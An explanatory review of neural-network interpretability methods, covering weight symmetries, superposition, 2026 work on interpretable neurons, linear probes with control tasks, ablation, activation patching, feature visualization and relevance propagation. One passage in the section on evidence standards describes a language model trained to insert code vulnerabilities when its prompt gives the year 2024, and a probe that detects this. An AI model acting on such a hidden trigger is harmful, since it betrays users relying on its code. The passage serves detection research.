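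They worked it out by asking how an engineer would have to choose the weights. The filter must measure changes in brightness, so it gives a positive value at the left edge of the stripe, a negative value at the right edge and zero elsewhere. Suppose the bias adds 0.1. If the stripe is brighter than its surroundings by 0.3, a simple filter gives 0.4 at the left edge and −0.2 at the right, and ReLU turns the −0.2 into 0. For a difference of 0.7, the left edge gives 0.8, but the right edge again gives 0. So the right edge appears as a gap in a row of 0.1s, however bright the stripe is. The output weights are zero on the left half, where the values depend on brightness, and fall steadily from the centre to the right end. The farther out the gap lies, the larger the weighted sum, which gives the radius.

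The trained weights closely resemble the ones Dagès and colleagues derived, though not exactly. They also explained why the network estimated the radius badly when the training data included stripes darker than their surroundings. They proved, under mild assumptions, that any choice of weights in this design would fail in some cases. A second convolutional layer would solve the problem.

The thirty-nine parameters could therefore be explained, but doing so took a mathematical derivation, even though the task's right answer was obvious from the start. Dagès and colleagues think it unreasonable to hope to explain every weight in a complex network this way.

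### Different numbers, same function

The example network for "exclusive or" can be rewritten without any effect on its outputs. Exchange its two intermediate units, together with their output weights:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

y = −2h1 + h2

Four of the nine parameters now have different values, but the network computes the same function. A layer of n units has n! equivalent orderings. For 128 units, that is about 3.9 × 10^215, and each additional hidden layer multiplies the total.

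ReLU allows a second kind of change. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) is c × ReLU(z). In the original network, multiply the weights and bias of h2 by 10 and divide its output weight by 10:

h2 = ReLU(10x1 + 10x2 − 10)

y = h1 − 0.2h2

Again the outputs stay the same. Someone who judged the importance of h2 by its output weight would think the unit had become a tenth as important. The output weight can be interpreted only together with the weights that lead into the unit. Since c can be any positive number, there are infinitely many equivalent versions.

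These symmetries cause little trouble for someone studying one finished network. Whichever order the two units are in, one counts the 1s and the other becomes active only when there are two 1s. The person studying the network can also set the scale by convention, for instance by rescaling every unit so that its incoming weights have the same overall size.

Comparing two networks is harder. If we average the parameters of the original example network and the version with exchanged units one by one, both intermediate units become ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5), and both output weights become −0.5. For inputs with zero, one and two 1s, the averaged network gives 0, −0.5 and −1.5, so it does not compute "exclusive or", although both of the networks we averaged do so perfectly.

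Training starts from random values, so two runs have no reason to put similar units in the same places. If an engineer retrained AlexNet from different random values, channel 151 of the fifth layer would probably have nothing to do with faces. The 2015 argument rests on the hope that studying one network will help with the next. For that to happen, the lessons must be about what units do, because their positions and the sizes of their weights will not carry over.

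### Whether units mean more than random mixtures

Individual units may not do anything that people can name. Even in the example network, neither h1 nor h2 alone represents the main concept, that exactly one input is 1. Only the combination h1 − 2h2 does. The idea that networks spread concepts over several units goes back to work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 1986, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

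Researchers usually worked out what a unit detects by collecting the images that activate it most and looking for a common theme. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random mixtures of a layer's units, and the images seemed to have a common theme just as often. If that were right, a face channel would not be special, because any mixture of units would look like a detector of something. People would be studying individual units only because they are easy to list.

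A weakness of this evidence is that people are good at finding themes in sets of pictures. In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human judgement with a measurement. They merged several collections of images with labels for objects, parts, materials, scenes and textures, added a colour name for every point, and tested every unit against 1,197 concepts. Most of the labels mark exact regions, but those for scenes and textures apply to whole images. (In a convolutional layer, a unit here means a whole channel.) For each unit they took the strongest 0.5% of its activations over all images and positions, and marked the corresponding regions of the photographs. They then compared these regions with, say, all the outlined lamps:

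score = area in both the marked regions and the lamps / area in either

A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04, which is a lenient threshold. If a unit marks 100 points and the lamps cover 100 points, an overlap of eight points is enough, since 8/192 is just over 0.04. Bau and colleagues found that stricter or looser thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

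One experiment tested whether random directions in a layer match concepts as often as individual units do. It used the 256 channels in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on 2.4 million photographs of places. A random rotation of this 256-dimensional space made each new unit a mixture of all the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network's outputs stay exactly the same. After the rotation, the number of distinct concepts detected by at least one unit fell by 80%, though it should have stayed about the same if concepts lay in most directions. Partial rotations reduced the number less.

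So units are special, at least in this layer, as one would expect since ReLU acts on each unit separately. The experiment also shows that a layer can lose most of its readable units without losing any accuracy. Bau and colleagues concluded that interpretability has to be measured separately from how well a representation distinguishes the classes.

Human raters gave a rough idea of how many channels people can describe. They looked at the image patches that activated each channel most, and agreed with an earlier human-written description for 194 of the 256 channels in the fifth layer and 882 of the 1,376 channels (about 64%) in all five convolutional layers. The number of channels is also a more useful measure of the task than the 60 million parameters, because a person could get through 1,376 channels.

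But the method records only the best match for each channel. A channel that detects lamps and also responds to something unrelated is counted as a lamp detector, and the rotation experiment would not reveal the second response.

### How a layer could store more features than it has units

Researchers soon found units with several roles and called these units *polysemantic*. For example, one unit in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023).

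The leading explanation came from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. A feature, in their sense, is a property of the input that the network represents. Superposition is the storage of more features than a layer has units, as overlapping patterns of activation. Two units, for instance, can store three features:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
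| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph, the three patterns point away from the centre, 120° apart. The next layer calculates how much of a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in that feature's row and adding the results. When only A is present, the totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU sets the negative totals to 0, so the output is exactly right.

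This arrangement works only if features rarely occur together. When A and B are both present, the combined activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the next layer detects each feature at half its proper strength. When all three are present, their patterns cancel out and the next layer detects none of them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found similar arrangements when each feature was rare. When features were common, the networks stored the most important ones separately and dropped the rest.

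If large networks did the same, people couldn't work out which features a layer represents by looking at its units one at a time. Unit 1 changes with features A, B and C, which may have nothing in common except that they seldom occur together. A linear probe could still detect each feature, but only if someone already knew which feature to look for. And a layer with a few thousand units could hold many more features than that, all of which people would need to identify.

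By 2023 many researchers had accepted this view. Anthropic concluded that the unit is the most natural part of the network for computation but not for human understanding. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as the sum of a few patterns from a long list, and researchers hoped that each pattern would stand for one feature.

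### The return to single units

In 2026 several groups went back to the units of language models and found them much easier to interpret than expected. These units are in the transformer layers that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that explaining what a model does takes no more units than sparse-autoencoder features. This removed one practical reason for preferring the sparse autoencoder.

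In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation from the start. Cammarata had helped produce the best-known early evidence for superposition, a 2020 analysis in which a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog units. Cammarata now says that no later unit puts the car feature back together, as superposition would require, and knows of no other published case.

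The strongest part of the essay is an experiment on InceptionV1. The people who first studied the units in its last layer could make sense of almost none of them. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary design improvements from later years, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were readable too. Units in the smaller versions covered broader concepts. For example, a smaller version had one unit for many kinds of car, where a larger version had separate units for specific cars. Superposition predicts instead that a smaller network should pack more unrelated features into each unit.

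The evidence for language models is rougher. Modern units can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". Preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many of the secondary functions seem to have grown out of the main one. One unit first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

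Counting poles makes the result look better, because a unit that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. The percentages also depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one thing. Cammarata acknowledges that the thresholds matter and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

A more formal study followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, had AI agents describe units in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checked whether the descriptions led to correct predictions. Given a description, another model could tell a passage that activates the unit from a random passage with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write text that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words).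 Descriptions that pass tests like these cannot just be themes that people imagined in a set of examples. Tigges and colleagues still found some truly polysemantic units, and their descriptions work best where activations are strong.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap suggest that earlier researchers saw so many polysemantic units because they mostly asked what makes a unit active. Shone and Dunlap instead asked what a unit contributes once it is active. A unit always adds the same pattern, multiplied by its activation, to the transformer's running list of numbers (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). One unit in Llama 3.1 8B becomes active in passages about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in passages about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated,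 but in both cases the unit pushes the model towards the word "John".

In the sampled cases, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But concepts are still spread across units, so Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those units stood for something related to the fact, so a person could follow how the model recalled it, but only by looking at all of them.

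The disagreement between work from 2023 and 2026 is therefore partly about definitions. Weak activations look messier than strong ones, and inputs look messier than contributions, so how readable a unit seems depends on which of these a researcher examines. The retrained InceptionV1 and the successful predictions are also new evidence. Superposition does occur in small artificial networks, but the case that it makes the units of large networks unreadable is much weaker than it was in 2023.

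Size makes a model harder to explain even when its units are readable. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of unit activations at each step raises the loss of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same 2.9% as a limit and measured how many units 23 open models need for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needs about twenty times as many units because it has so many more in total. Even if every unit had a perfect description, the full explanation of a single predicted word would get longer as models grow.

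The reading would take a person a thousand years, but that matters less now that AI agents can do much of it. The agents produce a very long catalogue, though, and someone who wants to understand the model still has to find the few entries relevant to a given question.

### Single weights

The 2015 premise is about parameters, not units. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested parameters one at a time in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set a single weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. In a model trained on program code, for example, one weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

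To check a rule, they kept the weight only where the rule applies. If the rule is right, this should undo most of the damage caused by removing the weight everywhere. They also did the reverse, keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should undo almost none of the damage. The score is the smaller of the share of the damage that the first test undoes and one minus the share that the second test undoes. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and its rule applies to no more than half of the text. Without the limit on how much text a rule can cover, the rule "always" would pass for every weight. For "import" and "from", the first test undid all the damage and the second undid none.

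They applied the test to two weight-sparse models, in which training forces 98% to 99% of the weights to zero, and to two ordinary dense models. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparse, program code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
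| dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Most of the apparent successes in the dense models did not repeat reliably across the ten new samples. Removing a single weight from a dense model usually changes very little, so its score depends heavily on which text the researchers used.

The true shares may be higher, because the rules can refer only to nearby words and would miss a weight that matters whenever a passage is about a person. Changing the language model that writes the rules also shifted the shares by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. All four models are tiny by current standards.

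In ordinary dense networks, however, researchers can describe most units they examine in large models but almost no single weights in small ones. In the sparse model for program code, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a unit that becomes active on numbers and has only nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights depend on the number's length, with some weights for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. A similar unit in a dense model would have hundreds or thousands of input weights, and a person might correctly label it "detects numbers" without being able to say what any single weight does.

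## What it takes to understand an intermediate layer

A label such as "detects numbers" describes the inputs that make a unit active. It leaves open what else an observer could learn from the layer, and whether later layers do anything with the unit's activation. So there are three questions to keep apart:

1. What activates a unit?
2. What information does a layer contain?
3. What does the network use?

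Channel 151, in the fifth layer of a near copy of AlexNet, detects faces. Its responses to the faces of people, a cat and lions show what activates it. Yosinski and colleagues' explanation is that detecting faces helps the network identify other classes. This is a claim about what the network uses, and they report no experiment in which they switched the channel off to test it.

### What activates a unit

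Finding out what activates a unit is hard because the training images that activate it most may not show everything it responds to. The nine that most activated channel 151 all showed human faces, so anyone relying on them would have called it a human face detector. Yosinski and colleagues discovered its response to the cat and the lions only because they could try other images. Channel 2 in the same layer responded most strongly to dog faces, but also responded to flowers on a blanket. None of its top nine images contained flowers, although there was a hint of them in feature visualization, which generates images to activate a chosen unit.

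Units can respond selectively to faces even in an untrained network, so such a response does not show that training produced a face detector. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and, without training it, showed it grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. About 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth layer responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures. These units also responded more to faces in sets of pictures that the researchers had not used to select them.

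These units are less impressive than channel 151, which became active wherever a face appeared. Baek and colleagues counted each position in a channel as a separate unit, because positions that share a filter had different preferences. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, also found units in an untrained AlexNet that preferred faces, bodies, scenes or words. They made up 14.6% of the sixth layer, compared with 35.7% after training. Their preferences were much weaker than those in the trained network and did not carry over to a second set of pictures. The second set was in colour and had new pictures of every category, which may be why the result differs from that of Baek and colleagues. Training evidently matters a great deal, but the presence of a few face-preferring units is not enough to prove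 that it does.

### What information a layer contains

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting a linear probe to each layer. The probe takes the layer's activations h for an image and computes

probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

W has one row of weights per class and b has one bias per class, so Wh + b gives one score per class. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first class is correct, the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.4, and it falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1. Gradient descent adjusts W and b to lower the average loss over many labelled images.

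Fitting a probe is a convex problem. With scores z1, …, zD, the loss for one image is

ln(e^z1 + … + e^zD) − (score of the correct class)

The logarithm is a convex function of the scores, meaning it never curves downward. The scores are weighted sums of fixed activations, so the loss is a convex function of W and b. Averaging any two settings of the probe therefore gives a probe whose loss is no higher than the average of their losses. By contrast, averaging two perfect versions of the "exclusive or" network gave a network that did not work. A convex loss has no valleys other than the lowest one, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor solution. This makes bad luck in training unlikely to explain why a probe does worse on one layer than on another. The probe can still overfit if a layer has very many activations, which is why Alain and Bengio tested their probes on new images.

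Alain and Bengio also fitted probes while the network was still training. The activations depend on the network's weights, so the probe's loss has derivatives with respect to those weights too. If gradient descent used those derivatives, it would change the layer being measured to suit the probe. Alain and Bengio therefore block these gradients by treating h as a constant when computing the derivatives of the probe's loss, so that this loss changes only W and b. They compare probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once.

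One network they measured was ResNet-50, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet. It has 16 blocks of layers, and each block adds its result to the representation it receives. The table gives the share of new images that the probe misclassified when choosing among 1,000 classes.

| Place in ResNet-50 | Channels | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| input | 3 | 0.99 |
| block 1 | 256 | 0.94 |
| block 7 | 512 | 0.76 |
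| block 8 | 1,024 | 0.77 |
| block 13 | 1,024 | 0.51 |
| block 16 | 2,048 | 0.31 |

The error falls at every block except the eighth, where it rises by a hundredth. Alain and Bengio were surprised that the decline was so regular, because the training loss directly pushes only the last layer to be readable by a linear classifier.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the early layers. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over all positions in the image, which left one number per channel. At the input, that would leave only the average amounts of red, green and blue, which are not enough to recognize a dog. Later layers have more channels, so their probes also received more numbers. But the error still drops from 0.77 to 0.51 between blocks 8 and 13, which all have 1,024 channels, so the number of channels cannot explain the whole trend.

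A probe can also score well on a network that hasn't been trained. Alain and Bengio put linear probes at every step of a small classifier for handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. When the weights were still random, the probes' error already fell from 8% to 2% on the way through the network. The first ReLU made the largest difference. A linear step before it can improve a linear probe's score only a little, because the probe's own weights can include the same step. After training, the error fell at nearly every step.

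### Less information, but easier to read

It may seem that later layers know more about the image. They cannot, because each layer computes its activations from the layer before and has no other source of information. The *data processing inequality* states this formally. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Let X be the correct class, Y an earlier layer and Z a later one. The later layer then contains at most as much information about the class as the earlier one, although a probe may read it far more accurately.

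Alain and Bengio illustrate this by showing a photograph of a lion in the savannah beside a hex dump of the same image, the long string of characters that encodes the file. The string contains all the information in the picture, but a person would need the picture to recognize the lion in time to escape.

The "exclusive or" network does the same on a small scale. If its four possible inputs are equally likely, the input contains two bits of information. The intermediate layer gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same representation, so the information about which input was the 1 is lost. This leaves three different representations, which contain 1.5 bits. The correct answer is one bit, and both the input and the intermediate layer contain all of it. No linear probe can read the answer from the input without error, because no straight line separates the inputs with different answers. A linear probe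 on the intermediate layer gets all four right.

A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can extract information from a layer. A high score shows that the layer contains the information, but when the score is low, the layer may still contain it in a form that a linear classifier can't easily extract.

Researchers can fit probes for classes that the network was not trained to label. For example, a researcher could label photographs by whether they contain a face and fit a probe to the fifth layer of AlexNet. A single unit can also serve as a small probe. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and bedrooms. The network had no label for airplanes, but unit 150 in its last convolutional layer responded to them. By checking only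 whether this unit's highest activation passed a threshold, the researchers could separate airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The layer therefore contains information about airplanes, much of it available from one unit.

### How much of the work the probe does

The probe is trained, so it may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the layer. This became a serious concern when researchers used probes to find out what language models had learned about grammar. Suppose a probe is trained to label each word as a noun, verb, and so on. If the word can be identified from the layer, a flexible probe can memorize that "dog" is usually a noun, so a high score is weak evidence that the model represents grammar.

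Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 grammatical categories. Every "dog" might count as a verb, whatever the sentence. These labels follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call this a *control task*, and define a probe's selectivity as

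selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| with an intermediate layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| with an intermediate layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000 extra units raise the score on the real task by only 0.1 points but the score on the random task by 21.6, so they mostly help the probe memorize. The linear probe also memorizes a good deal.

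Selectivity can also change which layer looks better, so ranking layers by probe accuracy alone can be misleading. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, versus 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to identify each word, and so to memorize labels.

The same observation exposes a weakness in control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. The random labels depend on the identity of the word, so a layer that makes that identity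 easy to read contributes to the probe's score.

Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them around the shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, one task shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5.

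### What the network uses

The main criticism of probes, which applies even when they memorize nothing, is that the information they read from a layer need not affect the network's output. For example, we could add a third intermediate unit, h3 = ReLU(x1), to the "exclusive or" network and give it an output weight of zero. A probe could then determine from the intermediate layer whether x1 is 1, which was impossible before, but h3 would have no effect on the output.

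Ablation can detect this. Setting h3 to zero changes nothing, while setting h2 to zero changes only the output for (1, 1), from 0 to 2. Someone who tested only the other three inputs would wrongly conclude that h2 is useless.

Researchers had a similar dispute about large networks. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that units which respond mainly to one class were no more important to a network than other units. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, removing such units tended to do less damage than removing others, although this pattern came mostly from the early layers. The finding seemed to undermine the study of units like channel 151, because if the units that are easiest to describe matter least, describing them will not explain much about the network.

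Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They took an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place and removed single units (again, whole channels) from its fifth layer, the layer that contains the face channel in the ImageNet version. Removing one that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing units that responded mainly to one class caused the largest drops in single classes, so the two papers' measurements are compatible.

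Ablation can also show whether a few units are enough. In the scene network, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The test was to tell ski resorts from all other scenes, with chance at 50%:

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
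|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units eliminates 89% of the 31.4 points above chance, and keeping only those 20 preserves 88%. The results for the other classes were similar on average. This is good evidence that the network recognizes a ski resort partly by detecting things that people would also mention. Bau and colleagues picked the units using training images and measured the effect on different images, so the result does not come from choosing units that happened to matter for the test images.

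For faces, the closest test comes from Prince and colleagues, who trained an AlexNet on ImageNet without labels, by making it give similar representations to altered versions of the same image. They then set all the units that preferred faces to zero and measured how often the right category was among the network's five best guesses. The worst-affected categories included several breeds of dog, as well as "seat belt" and "cradle", whose photographs often contain people. The ten worst-affected categories lost 53.2 points of accuracy on average. Silencing the units that preferred scenes instead raised accuracy on the same ten categories by 2.4 points. When equal numbers of random units were silenced, no particular categories stood out.

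Prince and colleagues also found that the more a category normally activated a group of units, the more the network's accuracy on that category tended to fall when they silenced the group. So in this network, what activates units is a fair guide to their function. This fits Yosinski and colleagues' explanation of channel 151, that detecting faces helps the network recognize other classes. It does not show that the explanation is right for that channel, because Prince and colleagues silenced face units in many layers at once, in a network trained without labels.

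Ablation can understate a unit's importance. If several units do the same job, removing one may have no effect because the others make up for it. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes this objection to the earlier studies of single units, and suggests that this compensation could explain their conflicting results. It adds that removing units from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to develop such units. Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance. If someone sets h1 to zero in the "exclusive or" network while the input is (1, 1), h2 stays at 1 and the output is −2. This result partly reflects how the network behaves with a combination of activations that no input produces.

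### What counts as evidence in 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside* sets out standards for all three kinds of claim. A description of a unit should help people predict what the model does on inputs they have not seen better than they could without it. Different people should also interpret the description the same way. A set of nine striking images does not meet this standard, even if the label someone gives it is right.

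According to the review, a probe can provide evidence that a layer contains information if researchers report a control task, use the simplest probe that works and repeat the measurement with different random seeds and data. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, and high accuracy does not prove that the model uses it. A probe that warns of harmful behaviour only needs the information to be present, whether or not the model uses it. For example, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. A linear probe predicted almost perfectly when the harmful behaviour was about to appear.

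Claims about use require an intervention. One method, *amnesic probing*, starts from a probe with weights w and removes the part of the activations that the probe reads:

new h = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

For h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), h · w is 4 and w · w is 2, so the new activations are (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). Their dot product with w is 0, so the probe's score no longer depends on the input. If the model then does worse at its own task, that suggests it was using the information, although the removal may also have damaged other information. If the model does just as well, it may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

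*Activation patching* replaces activations instead of erasing them. A researcher copies the relevant activations from a run on an input that has some property into a run on an input that lacks it, then checks whether the output shifts accordingly. The review also recommends the two tests that Bau and colleagues used in their ski resort experiment, removing the chosen parts and keeping only those parts. Researchers should compare both results with those for equally large random sets of parts, and check that the model's other behaviour survives. According to the review, the sets of connected parts that researchers identify this way are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

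## What explanation methods could show between 2015 and 2017

Between 2015 and 2017, researchers mostly used two kinds of methods to explain trained networks. One makes pictures of what a unit responds to, and the other marks the parts of the input that led to a single prediction. A few researchers measured whole layers instead, using linear probes, Network Dissection, or SVCCA, a 2017 method for comparing the representations in two layers or two networks. Researchers developed amnesic probing and activation patching only years after Yosinski and colleagues made their argument.

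The 2015 argument is about layers, so it depends mainly on the pictures of units. Explanations of single predictions became at least as popular, but most of them reveal little about the layers between input and output.

### Pictures of what a unit responds to

A photograph that strongly activates a channel contains many things, and the activation alone doesn't show which of them matters. Zeiler and Fergus addressed this with a *deconvolutional network*, which works backwards from one activation to the image. Besides filters and ReLU, it has to reverse max pooling, which divides a channel into small blocks and keeps only the largest activation in each.

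The researcher runs a photograph through the original network, picks one activation and sets all others in that layer to zero. Three steps then lead to the layer below, and the researcher repeats them until they reach the pixels:

1. *Unpool.* Pooling loses the position of each maximum, so the researcher records it on the way up. If a block contains 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, pooling keeps 0.9. On the way down, the value returns to the second position and the other three positions get zeros.
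2. *Rectify.* The researcher applies ReLU again, because the activations in the original layer were never negative.
3. *Filter.* The original filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, spread each value over the patch it came from.

Each reconstruction resembles a small piece of the original photograph in which some structures stand out. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine photographs with the strongest activations seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed the grass in their backgrounds.

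Zeiler and Fergus checked their reconstructions by sliding a grey square over a photograph. When the square covered the structure shown in the reconstruction, the channel's activity dropped sharply. The same experiment showed that a prediction can depend on a different part of the photograph from the one that produces the strongest response in a layer. In a photograph of a car, the most active channel in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on a wheel. In another photograph, the most active channel responded to people's faces while the prediction depended on a dog.

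To study whole layers, they also hid the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and measured how consistently each layer's representation changed. A lower score means a more consistent change. In the fifth layer, hiding an eye or the nose gave scores of 0.067 to 0.079, and hiding random parts gave 0.107. The fifth layer therefore seems to treat a left eye similarly from one dog to the next. In the seventh layer, the difference almost disappeared. Five photographs are very few, but the experiment at least tests what a layer does with a part of the image.

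Feature visualization by optimization can start from a random image, whereas a deconvolutional network needs an existing photograph. The researcher computes the derivative of a unit's activation with respect to every pixel and changes each pixel in the direction that raises the activation. This is like training, except that the image changes while the parameters stay fixed. The activation rises quickly, but the image usually looks like noise.

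Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Some edge filters in the first layer respond to broad changes in brightness and others to fine stripes. In one experiment, the five broadest filters had an average activation of 90, while the five finest averaged 5.4. To draw equally on both kinds, a second-layer unit therefore needs weights about 17 times as large for the fine filters. The derivatives pass back through the same weights, so every step changes fine detail much more than broad shapes.

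Their remedy is to make the image slightly more natural after each step:

x ← r(x + η × ∂a/∂x)

Here x is the image, a is the unit's activation and η sets the size of the step. The operation r, called a regularizer, can shrink all values towards the average image, blur the image, erase pixels with small values, or erase pixels that contribute little to the activation. Measuring every pixel's contribution exactly would take one run of the network per pixel, so Yosinski and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the pixel's value by the derivative of the activation with respect to that pixel. The combination they liked best shrinks the values by 0.01% at each step, blurs the image at every fourth step, and erases no pixels.

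The regularizer, rather than the network, may supply part of what makes a picture recognizable. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, warn that an overly strong model of natural images can dominate the picture and hide the network's failures. They made images of handwritten digits with weak and strong regularizers, and the network classified all of them with full certainty, although only the strongly regularized ones looked realistic. Yosinski and colleagues, however, used weak regularizers. A blur affects only neighbouring pixels, yet their pictures include beetles with a coherent shape more than 100 pixels across, so most of that shape probably comes from the network's parameters.

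Optimization can also target a whole layer. Lipton describes how Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi searched for an image whose representation matched a given photograph's. Even from the sixth layer of AlexNet, they recovered the photograph with high fidelity. That layer evidently keeps much more information than the name of the object, although the experiment doesn't show how much of it later layers use.

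### Explanations of one prediction

*Sensitivity analysis* is the simplest way to explain a single prediction. If f is the network's score for a class, the importance of input i is

R_i = (∂f/∂x_i)²

A saliency map shows these derivatives as an image, one per pixel. They are easy to compute because training already uses the same procedure, but they measure how the score would change if the pixels changed, not how much each pixel contributed to it. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. Changing the flowers' pixels in the right way would reveal more of the rooster and raise the score, so the flowers can get a high sensitivity even though they are not a reason for seeing a rooster.

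*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides up the score itself. It starts with the whole score at the output and passes it back layer by layer:

R_j = sum over k of [x_j w_jk / (sum over i of x_i w_ik)] × R_k

R_k is the relevance of unit k in the upper layer, x_j is the activation of unit j in the lower layer, and w_jk is the weight between them. A lower-layer unit receives a larger share of R_k if it is more active or has a larger weight. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of the inputs add up to f(x). In practice, researchers add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the total is only approximately preserved.

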